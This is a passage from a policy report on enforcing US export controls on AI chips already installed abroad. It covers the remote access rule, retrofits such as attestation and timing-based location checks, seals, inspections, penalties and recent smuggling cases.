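BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle whether it already has this power, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power that it believes it has. The objection is stronger for installed chips than for new ones. Shipping new H100s to a data center that the seller knows will serve Chinese companies is a physical export, and BIS routinely controls exports by their end use. But when an operator gives a new customer access to chips that it installed years ago, only data moves, so BIS depends entirely on treating the new customer as a change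 of end use. If a court rejected that argument, the rule could remain valid for new chips but not for installed ones.

### A Malaysian data center with 2,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian company imported 2,000 H100s in 2024, when sending them to Malaysia required no licence. The chips have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, so the threshold is 38 per cent of the site's total. The table shows how the rule applies to the company if a single Chinese customer was renting part of the site before the rule took effect.

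| H100s rented to the Chinese customer | Share of the site | Million TPP | New threshold | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 7.9 | Not exceeded | Not exceeded |
| 900 | 45% | 14.2 | Exceeded | Not exceeded |
| 1,200 | 60% | 19.0 | Exceeded | Exceeded |

The company can probably continue renting the 500 chips to the customer without a licence. If the customer asks for another 400 in March 2027, the company needs a licence before it agrees, because BIS would treat the increase as an in-country transfer. The 90-day period does not apply to new arrangements. The same would be true if the company offered the extra 400 chips at a linked site in Singapore.

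With 900 chips, the company has until 17 February to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for most shipments of advanced chips to China. The company could instead move at least 143 chips to other customers, since the remaining 757 would total just under 12 million TPP. If it does neither, it risks losing access to new US chips. That risk is serious in Malaysia because it is one of five countries for which the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips, whatever their use, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary.

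According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia told data center operators in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Following this advice would keep the Malaysian company below the 50 per cent line in BIS's reading of the 2023 control, but Chinese customers could still be using 980 of its H100s, or 15.5 million TPP, which is well above the new threshold.

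With 1,200 chips, the company has a harder choice. To keep its customer, it must apply for a licence and describe an arrangement that BIS may think was illegal from the start. It could disclose the arrangement voluntarily, which usually reduces a penalty, but that would give BIS evidence for a claim the company might have defeated in court. It could also end the contract and say nothing. BIS might never learn of the arrangement, although the customer, the chip supplier or a former employee could reveal it.

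The Vanguard USA reported in November that Malaysia's trade minister planned to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could confirm that the company has 2,000 H100s and is running them, but BIS would need the company's contracts or usage logs to tell whether the Chinese customer was using 500 or 1,200.

### Data centers inside the United States

The same Chinese customer could rent 1,200 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24. The National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and that an in-country transfer can take place only abroad. Other US rules may still bar particular customers.

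The exemption depends on where the chips are, so a US company's data center in Malaysia falls under the new control just as a Malaysian company's does. BIS can more easily get records from an operator in Texas, but the computing power there is equally useful to the customer, so BIS's argument for restricting it still applies. The Remote Access Security Act might allow BIS to close this gap.

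## Adding controls to chips already installed

The remote access rule gives operators new duties but doesn't change the chips, so BIS has to rely on contracts, logs and operators' reports. A retrofit, which is a control added to a chip, server or data center after installation, can supply evidence that requires less trust in the owner. The least intrusive retrofits are software packages, which work best on recent chips because they rely on features inside the chip. The most intrusive ones, such as seals and site inspections, work on chips of any make or age.

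### Software and firmware updates

The simplest retrofit is a program that reports which chips a server contains. Nvidia announced one, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for managing data centers. The operator installs a small background program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' temperature, power use, errors and software versions and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows the operator an inventory of its fleet. The agent cannot change any settings. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip that turns up in a forbidden country.

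Fleet Intelligence requires little of the chip or its owner. The service is free. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide for some Linux systems, the operator needs administrator rights and driver version 510 or newer. Early versions did not support the A100, but the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list support for it from version 1.4. An operator that already uses automated tools to manage its servers could probably cover 5,000 chips in a few days.

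However, the agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could feed it false readings. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the readings were true.

A chip's firmware is much harder for owners to interfere with. Modern AI chips generally accept only firmware that the maker has signed, so an owner can refuse an update but cannot easily write a substitute. A regulator also has to stop owners from installing an update for an inspection and then returning to the old version. Nvidia already discourages one kind of rollback. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, it warns owners who use its security features with Hopper server board firmware 1.8.0 or later that it does not support going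 back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Such a restriction helps only after the owner has installed the new version, and a chip that never receives the update keeps working as before.

Installing firmware costs the owner little. If each server is out of use for an hour, the owner of a cluster of 5,000 H100s loses $10,000 in rental revenue at $2 per chip-hour. The operator can update servers in batches between jobs, though it may have to pause a training run that uses the whole cluster.

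### Attestation on different generations of chip

Attestation makes a software report much harder to fake. A chip that supports it contains a secret key, and a certificate from the maker ties that key to the individual chip. When the agent requests evidence, the chip measures its firmware and signs the result. Nvidia's attestation service checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence repeats this every day or whenever the operator requests it. A pass shows that a genuine chip with a known identity is running approved firmware, but not where the chip is, who is using it or what workload it is running.

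Support for attestation varies by generation:

| Chip | Monitoring by Fleet Intelligence | Attestation by Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Yes | No | No |
| H100 (2022) | Yes | No | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other makers' chips | No | No | Depends on the maker |

Intel (2026) lists the H100 among the chips that Intel's attestation service can check, so the H100's hardware can evidently sign attestation evidence. But that service works with chips in confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the rest of the server. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence attests chips in ordinary mode, but only Blackwell and later generations. An H100 owner would therefore have to switch to confidential computing or wait for Nvidia to extend its software. Switching requires a suitable main processor, firmware and driver,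 and it can slow some work. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the H100, so the A100 has neither option.

Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026, so Fleet Intelligence could then have attested roughly half of that capacity at most. But on 30 November, Nvidia said the tool covered only a little over 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's new requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use the tool should raise the figure, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the requirement starts or which chip generations it covers.

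Other chipmakers would need their own systems. Google may have the least work to do, since Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that it already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security. Google and Amazon were the sole owners of the chips they had designed by the end of 2025, so each could update its whole fleet without persuading customers. A regulator would want independent tests of these updates, because the company under inspection would have written the firmware. AMD, like Nvidia, sells to many owners and would have to get each of them to install an update. Huawei's firmware and sales records are beyond an American agency's reach.

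Researchers are also trying to identify chips without relying on stored keys, which somebody with physical access might be able to extract. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. In small-scale tests, their method correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. If it also worked on A100s, it could give them an identity check that they now lack. But somebody would first have to record each chip's fingerprint while certain which chip it was, probably during an inspection. The tests were also too small to show whether the method could tell millions of chips apart.

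### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Satellite positioning works badly for locating chips in data centers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, warns that satellite signals may not reach indoors and that a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Locating chips by their distance from mobile phone masts would typically require an antenna on the chip, which rules out a retrofit. IAPS recommends measuring how long messages take to travel to and from the chip, because this probably needs no new hardware.

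The regulator, or a company working for it, sets up servers called landmarks at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is random, and no other device should have the key needed to sign it.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment causes delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away. An owner who deliberately delays replies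 only makes it harder to show that the chip is where it should be.

A regulator could set tighter distance limits by assuming typical internet speeds, but IAPS notes that a private fibre line can be faster than expected. The most cautious assumption is that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. That assumption raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres.

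Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur has to show that its chips are not in China, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. A chip that replies in 8 milliseconds must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore, or 1,200 on the most cautious assumption. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The same test is much harder to pass in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Even with a landmark in the city, the chip would have to sign and return the message in under 1.5 milliseconds. Extra landmarks help because the chip must lie inside the circle around every one of them.

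IAPS expects timing to locate chips to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the landmarks. According to Voltgrid News, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at best at about 20 miles (32 kilometres). A check with that accuracy cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centers. It also cannot identify the customer, so the result for an H100 in Malaysia would be the same if a Chinese company were renting it.

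Chips that are switched off cannot reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timing therefore gives little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. A regulator with a registry can at least see which chips did not reply. If 1,940 of a site's 2,000 registered chips reply, inspectors can ask to see the other 60. Some will have failed or be waiting for repair, and the owner should be able to produce them.

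Timing can also suggest that a chip has moved. If its replies from Kuala Lumpur suddenly take 40 milliseconds instead of 8, the regulator has reason to ask why, although a change in network routes could also cause the delay. An internet address is weaker evidence of location. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not establish their physical location, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

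### Cost and evidence

Developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, which shows that the method can work on a legacy generation that Fleet Intelligence does not attest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used landmarks on Google's existing cloud service, so a regulator may not need to build its own. The demonstration is much weaker evidence that the method would work across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

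IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At $25,000 each, $1 million would pay for only 13 landmarks for three years. That might be enough to check whether chips in a few countries have moved to China, but not to locate chips all over the world.

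The highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, comes to less than $2 a year for each of Nvidia's 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China. The estimates leave out some costs to owners, such as staff time and changes to firewalls that block outside messages. They also assume that the chip can already sign messages. Landmarks would not help with an A100 that cannot, whatever their price.

Estimates of the time needed to develop an update range from about six months, which IAPS considers possible for a firmware-based system, to roughly one year, which Avellar allows. Chipmakers typically need much longer, two to three years, to make a major change to a chip's design. Owners would also need time to install the update once it was ready.

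In September 2026, CSET published a comparison of the available methods. Its researchers concluded that timing and physical inspection were the two best ways to verify a chip's location, and that timing was more cost-effective. They recommended a timing system supplemented by a small number of inspections. The number needed will depend on the age of the chips. If only half of a country's chips can sign messages, inspectors have to check the other half in person.

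### The dispute over feasibility

Chipmakers have disputed that location checks are ready for general use. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in asking Congress for a full technical review before it passed a law. In March 2026, the association opposed the Chip Security Act, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by the Argentine news site Infobae.

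Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the requirements in technical discussions, the company's representatives said that of course they could meet them. He added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his claim.

Foster's account gives only one side of a private conversation, and he supports the bill. It also doesn't specify which chips the representatives meant. Nvidia controls the design of the chips it will ship next year, but it can update an H100 in a Malaysian data center only if the owner cooperates.

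Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool is better evidence of whether location checks can work. When Nvidia launched it, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. By 30 November 2026, Nvidia was presenting the tool as a way to verify chips' identity and location for BIS audits. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that location checks are unworkable, at least on Blackwell chips.

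The case is less clear for older chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that the checks would only extend attestation features that modern chips already have. This is a good argument for the H100, given the demonstration and Intel's service, but it does not apply to the A100, for which the industry's objection is still strong.

The two sides also expect different things from the technology. Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Checks used to enforce a treaty between rival governments might need to withstand that, but a smuggler has to weigh the cost of cheating against the profit. Avellar argues that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people can still get round it. Timing checks meet that lower standard much more easily.

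### Metering and operating licences

A location check requires the chip only to sign a message. Metering requires it to record how much computing it does, and an operating licence requires it to enforce a limit on that computing as well. Both need a counter that the chip's owner cannot reset, even by cutting the power or disconnecting the network. A licence must also control something the chip cannot run without, such as its clock speed. The chip has to protect these parts from an owner who can open the server.

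Engineers build secure storage and tamper protection into the silicon and its package. Firmware can use these features where they exist but cannot add them, which is why metering and licensing generally need new chips. The firmware licence that CNAS suggested is a partial exception, since it could run on a legacy chip, but only if the chip already has enough of these features and the owner installs the licence.

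Licensing needs stronger protection on each chip than location checks do. If an owner blocks location checks, the chip stops reporting and the regulator can send an inspector. But a chip whose licence check has been defeated keeps running at full speed, and the regulator may never find out.

Proposals for metering tend to focus on future sales for this reason. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing extra exports of chips with a new "High Security" certificate, and suggests metering as one way to qualify. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose in 2027 that every advanced chip check its licence before it can connect. If his bill covered legacy chips, many owners might be unable to comply.

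### Seals and enclosures

Physical retrofits need no special feature on the chip, so they work as well on an A100 or a Huawei chip as on a Blackwell. A seal is a numbered tag or a loop of wire or fibre that someone must break to open a server or remove it from its rack. An inspector records the numbers and checks on the next visit that the seals are intact. An enclosure protects a whole rack or section of a hall in the same way, often with a camera or sensor that records each entry.

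Sealing servers mostly requires labour. Suppose two technicians take half an hour to check and seal each server. The 625 servers in a cluster of 5,000 H100s would take 625 person-hours, which ten people could finish in about eight working days. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $62,500, or $12.50 per chip. Technicians can fit seals to the outside of a server while it is running.

Repairs make seals harder to maintain. At the 9 per cent annual failure rate suggested by Meta's training run, 450 of the 5,000 chips would fail each year, or almost nine a week. Technicians would have to break a seal for most of these repairs. The regulator could let them film the work, fit a numbered replacement seal and keep the failed part for collection. Enclosures also need openings for power, network cables and coolant.

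An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has removed or swapped the chips since the last visit. It does not show how the chips were used, and a simple seal does not alert the regulator when somebody breaks it. Electronic seals can send an alert, but they cost more and need a connection.

Adding a secure enclosure around the chip is far more disruptive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners return older chips for retrofitting, which would take the chips out of service. If each of the 5,000 H100s were away for four weeks, the owner would lose about $6.7 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of transport and retrofitting. The lost rent is about 3 per cent of the $200 million purchase price, so it might be acceptable for a few sensitive sites. Retrofitting millions of chips would also require workshops that don't yet exist.

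### Monitoring the network and power supply

A regulator can learn something about what chips are doing by measuring the traffic between them. When many servers train a model together, they commonly work on different examples and then combine their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections stored as 16-bit numbers is 200 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer is usually a few kilobytes of text. But large models can need several servers to produce one answer, so a monitor has to look at how many servers exchange data as well as how much they send.

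Network switches already count the traffic that passes through them, and an operator could start sharing those counts within days. A regulator that does not trust the operator would need its own devices on the cables. Installing them takes site visits and planned interruptions, so it might take months at a large data center. The devices can measure the volume and timing of traffic without reading its contents, which protects the owner's models and customers' data. Monitoring only the links between large groups of servers would reduce the cost.

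Restricting the same links can limit how many chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss built-in functions that could verify how chips are connected and enforce such a limit. On legacy hardware, an operator can get a similar effect by reconfiguring switches or removing cables. Sending 200 gigabytes takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, but 27 minutes at one gigabit a second. A training run that needs thousands of such exchanges becomes impractical at the slower speed. The limit is less effective against training methods that exchange data rarely, and inspectors have to check that nobody has added another cable.

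Power meters are even simpler. If an owner says that a cluster of 5,000 H100s is switched off, a steady draw of 6 megawatts would show otherwise. Meters are less reliable for measuring computing capacity, because the owner could replace the H100s with more efficient GB200s and keep the power draw the same.

Monitoring network traffic and power use depends little on which chips a cluster contains, because every AI chip needs electricity and every large training run needs a network. But the readings are only indirect evidence. They can show that a cluster is probably training a large model. However, BIS cannot determine from them what the model is for or whether the customer's parent company is headquartered in China.

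### Inspecting the whole site

Inspectors can combine all this evidence by comparing serial numbers with the registry, tracing cables between halls, reading power meters and checking repair records against missing chips. They only need a way to identify each chip, so inspection is the main option for A100s and for chips from makers that offer no attestation. The owner has to admit the inspectors, provide staff to accompany them and reveal details that competitors would like to know.

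Avellar considers on-site inspection effective but too costly for routine use, and would reserve it for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera, are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. Avellar suggests starting with timing checks and following up with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. BIS could also accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections, but no such scheme exists yet.

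Inspecting the largest sites would take a manageable number of people. If two inspectors spent a week at each data center above 10 megawatts twice a year, the estimated 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide would require 1,340 to 5,300 person-weeks of work. That is about 30 to 115 full-time inspectors, each spending 46 weeks a year on site. Including smaller data centers would add many more visits for much less computing capacity.

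Many sites will contain chips of several generations, so a regulator can reduce its work by checking each generation differently. At a data center with 3,000 Blackwell chips and 2,000 A100s, the Blackwell chips could respond to timing checks every day. Inspectors could then randomly sample serial numbers from only the A100s.

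## Getting owners to comply

Many owners of installed chips will register them, retrofit them or stop a forbidden use because the law requires it. For the rest, a regulator has to make refusing worse than complying.

### The owner's calculation

An owner who cares only about money complies when

C < p × F + V

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, F is the penalty, and V is the value of the future chips the owner would lose by refusing. V counts in full only if the supplier demands proof of compliance before selling more chips. If the supplier only cuts off violators it hears about, an owner might escape notice, and the last term shrinks to p × V.

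These quantities vary a lot between owners:

| Owner | Future purchases | Property within reach of US courts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud company | Very large and continuous | Almost everything | High, with many employees and auditors |
| Regional data center firm | Large if it is expanding | Little | Moderate |
| Shell company holding diverted chips | None under its own name | Almost nothing | Low until somebody looks for the chips |
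| State | Large, unless it makes its own chips | Little, and immunity protects much of it | Low at secret sites |

### Future chips, licences and blacklists

The threat of refusing future chips works best on regional firms, and Nvidia already uses it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for neoclouds that refuse the wider requirement it announced later that month.

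A firm planning to buy many new chips would probably accept inspections of its older ones to protect the order. News' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026) reports that the start-up Firmus and the data center company DayOne are planning a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam and expect up to 170,000 Nvidia chips for it in 2027 and 2028. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost more than $4 billion.

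BIS can itself cut off a company's supply by blacklisting it. Kurland (2024), then a BIS enforcement official, described two lists. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for US-controlled goods, which effectively restricts its access to them. The Unverified List is for companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm during a check. These companies can't use licence exceptions and face extra record-keeping.

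These lists also put pressure on states. Under a policy that Axelrod (2023) described to Congress when he led BIS enforcement, a foreign government has 60 days to allow a check that BIS has requested. After that, BIS may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. A government that keeps inspectors out therefore risks its companies' access to US technology. That risk matters to Indonesia or Malaysia, but much less to China, which already needs licences for the best US chips and has its own chipmakers.

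Refusing chips to a large US cloud company would be a weak threat, because carrying it out would damage the US AI industry. The threat would also be weak against a shell company, which has no future purchases to protect. The people behind it can buy through another one, and, as a researcher told Transformer, the old company disappears.

### Repairs, landlords and lenders

A chipmaker can also withdraw support and spare parts. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, a firm with 2,000 H100s that could not repair any of them would lose about 180 in the first year. Each would have earned about $17,500 a year in rent at $2 an hour. But the loss builds up slowly, and large cloud companies can do much of the support work themselves. Diverted chips usually have no valid warranty to lose. Withdrawing support can also backfire, because the owner may stop receiving the firmware updates that could add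 controls to its chips.

Other businesses can act faster. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia ended its contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power roughly 47,000 H100s, to another company, Tom's Hardware reported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court had found against it. Lenders can also apply pressure, because loan agreements often require borrowers to obey export law, and a serious violation may put the loan in default. Large customers can require the same in their rental contracts.

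Pressure from landlords, lenders and power suppliers works on regional firms that rent their buildings and borrow to buy chips. It has little effect on a state or a cash-rich company that owns its site. Eviction forces the owner to move the chips, so a regulator should record their serial numbers before a landlord or power supplier acts.

### Fines, prosecution and seizure

Fines work on companies whose money a court can reach. US law caps the civil penalty for an export violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the maximum, $252 million, on Applied Materials in February 2026 for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

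Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* quotes the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business and that this has changed. But even the Applied Materials penalty equals the price of only about 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, and the five largest owners hold about 14 million H100 equivalents. For companies this large, a court order backed by personal liability for executives is probably a stronger threat than a fine.

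Recent penalty totals also depend on very few cases. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 at just over $258 million, nearly all of it from Applied Materials. It also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. If BIS judges agents by that measure, they will have a reason to pursue solvent companies and neglect shell companies that cannot pay.

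Prosecutors can charge the people behind a shell company. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months in prison in fiscal 2025, or about 41 months per conviction, though the cases involved many kinds of goods, from aircraft parts to guns. The prospect of prison strongly deters an executive or middleman in the United States, but does little to deter someone whose government will not extradite them.

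Seizure is the only one of these penalties that takes the computing power away from the owner. BIS made 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, counting all kinds of goods. It can seize chips at a US port, but it depends on local police to seize them in a foreign data center. Seizing chips from a state's own data center is not realistic.

Owners who report their own violations can expect better treatment. The German company Bosch disclosed that it had supplied Huawei with sensors and software without the required licence. It paid BIS a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). The case offers some reassurance to operators unsure about their past rentals, although the penalty was still substantial.

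### Paying for compliance

A regulator can also lower C, the cost of complying. Fleet Intelligence, for example, is free. Paying owners makes the most sense when they are small or regional and are willing to comply but cannot afford the interruption. Payments become expensive when a retrofit takes chips out of service. Compensating the owners of Nvidia's 4 million Hopper chips outside China for four weeks' lost rent would cost $5.4 billion, about 23 times BIS's 2026 budget.

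Easier access to new chips is a cheaper reward for compliance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends streamlined access for companies that voluntarily verify their end users. The United States has made similar agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that let them invest in advanced chips under security conditions. A government could extend such conditions to chips already in the recipient country.

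### A regional firm and a shell company

In the first worked example, the Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s rents 900 of them to a Chinese customer, so under the remote access rule it must get a licence within 90 days or reduce the rental to 757 chips. Suppose BIS refuses the licence and the chips rent for $2 per chip-hour. If the customer accepts the smaller number and the other 143 chips go unrented for three months, the company loses about $0.6 million. If the customer leaves and the company needs six months to find other customers, it loses about $7.9 million.

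The rule specifies no fine for continuing an existing service, so we assume F is zero. The company plans to buy 4,000 new chips and expects to earn $8,000 on each after all costs, which makes V $32 million. The table compares the company's losses.

| Risk to future supply | Expected loss from ignoring the rule | If the customer accepts 757 chips (cost $0.6m) | If the customer leaves (cost $7.9m) |
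|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier demands proof first | $32m | Comply | Comply |
| Supplier acts only on detection, 25% chance | $8m | Comply | Almost even |
| Supplier acts only on detection, 10% chance | $3.2m | Comply | Ignore the rule |
| Company plans no purchases | $0 | Ignore the rule | Ignore the rule |

The 25 per cent figure is only illustrative. It matches the share of smuggling that Epoch AI assumes outsiders have detected, and hidden rentals may be harder to find. Requiring proof of compliance before a sale removes the need to guess the detection rate. But an owner with no plans to expand can ignore either version of the rule, so the regulator would need a real penalty to influence that owner.

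Suppose a shell company bought 2,000 H100s for $50 million and would give up a $20 million profit by not selling them in China. A fine of $100 million with a 25 per cent chance of detection is an expected loss of $25 million, which should be enough to deter the sale. But if the company has only $1 million left in its account when investigators arrive, its expected loss is $250,000. Since V is zero, the company sells the chips.

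Seizing the chips before the sale changes the result. If the chance of seizure is q, the company expects to gain (1 − q) × $20 million and lose q × $50 million. The deal loses money on average when q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Once the buyer has paid, seizing the chips no longer costs the seller anything, so deterring this company depends on how quickly investigators can act.

### How much BIS can check

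BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, including 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which works out to about 135 checks each. The post-shipment checks would be enough to visit every data center in the world above 10 megawatts, but BIS has to spread them over all the goods it controls.

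The number of officers had risen to 25 by 2026, and BIS has asked Congress to fund a total of more than 65. At the 2025 pace, 65 officers could carry out almost 8,800 checks a year. The request would also add 290 enforcement agents and raise the agency's budget from $235 million to $450 million. One officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none, according to an amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026).

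Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that BIS enforcement officials were overburdened, "with more cases and leads than they can handle". He thought the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

Some planned checks never happen. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that the bureau had approved on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The bureau had left 99 of them open, including 23 that nobody had carried out, and its managers learned of this only from the auditors. For 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the Chinese companies to an internal watch list.

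In fiscal 2024, BIS selected only 174 of almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, or about one in 10,000. That rate is too low to use as p for AI chips, because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to choose risky ones. But it means detection depends heavily on tips and intelligence. In July, Representative Julie Johnson pressed Kessler on BIS's lack of whistleblower protections, according to her office's *Johnson in Committee* (2026).

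The authorities also have limited time to bring cases. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that the limitation period for export violations is five years and that BIS has asked Congress to extend it to ten. Without an extension, cases over shipments in late 2022 will start to expire in late 2027, although someone who knowingly uses a smuggled chip today may be committing a new violation.

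### How long investigations take

Recent cases suggest that charges typically come about a year after the chips have left. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged a group with smuggling Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, ten to thirteen months before the charges. They also say investigators stopped two later shipments.

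The charges of March 2026 concern far more hardware. Prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. About $510 million of these allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If so, that diversion took a few weeks, while BIS's policy gives a foreign government 60 days just to allow a check. Prosecutors also say the group showed inspectors replica servers. Replicas could fool an inspector who only counts servers, but they could not pass a timing check that requires a genuine chip's key.

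Both sets of charges are allegations, but a Texas case, part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, has produced guilty pleas. In October 2025, a company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Soon afterwards, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* notes. Such reversals weaken deterrence if owners come to expect that restrictions will not last.

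The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, about a year after the company was founded, with no charges so far. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officials also inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive that June. But Reuters reviewed shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 (NDTV, *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit*, 2026). One supplier was a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte, so Nvidia's ban may not have stopped sales through other companies.

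In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks that appeared unused, but no AI chips. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went to China, possibly by private jet (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Nobody has proved this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but that is hard to reconcile with the gap of 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory.

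Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role and are still investigating the company and six other people.

Charge dates make detection look slower than it was, because investigators usually know of a diversion well before they go to court. But the average delay in known cases excludes undiscovered diversions. If a shell company can resell its chips within weeks, even a delay of a few months makes seizure unlikely. The same delay matters less for a regional firm, which will still be operating, and may still want new chips, when investigators finish.

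### Whether strict enforcement drives buyers away

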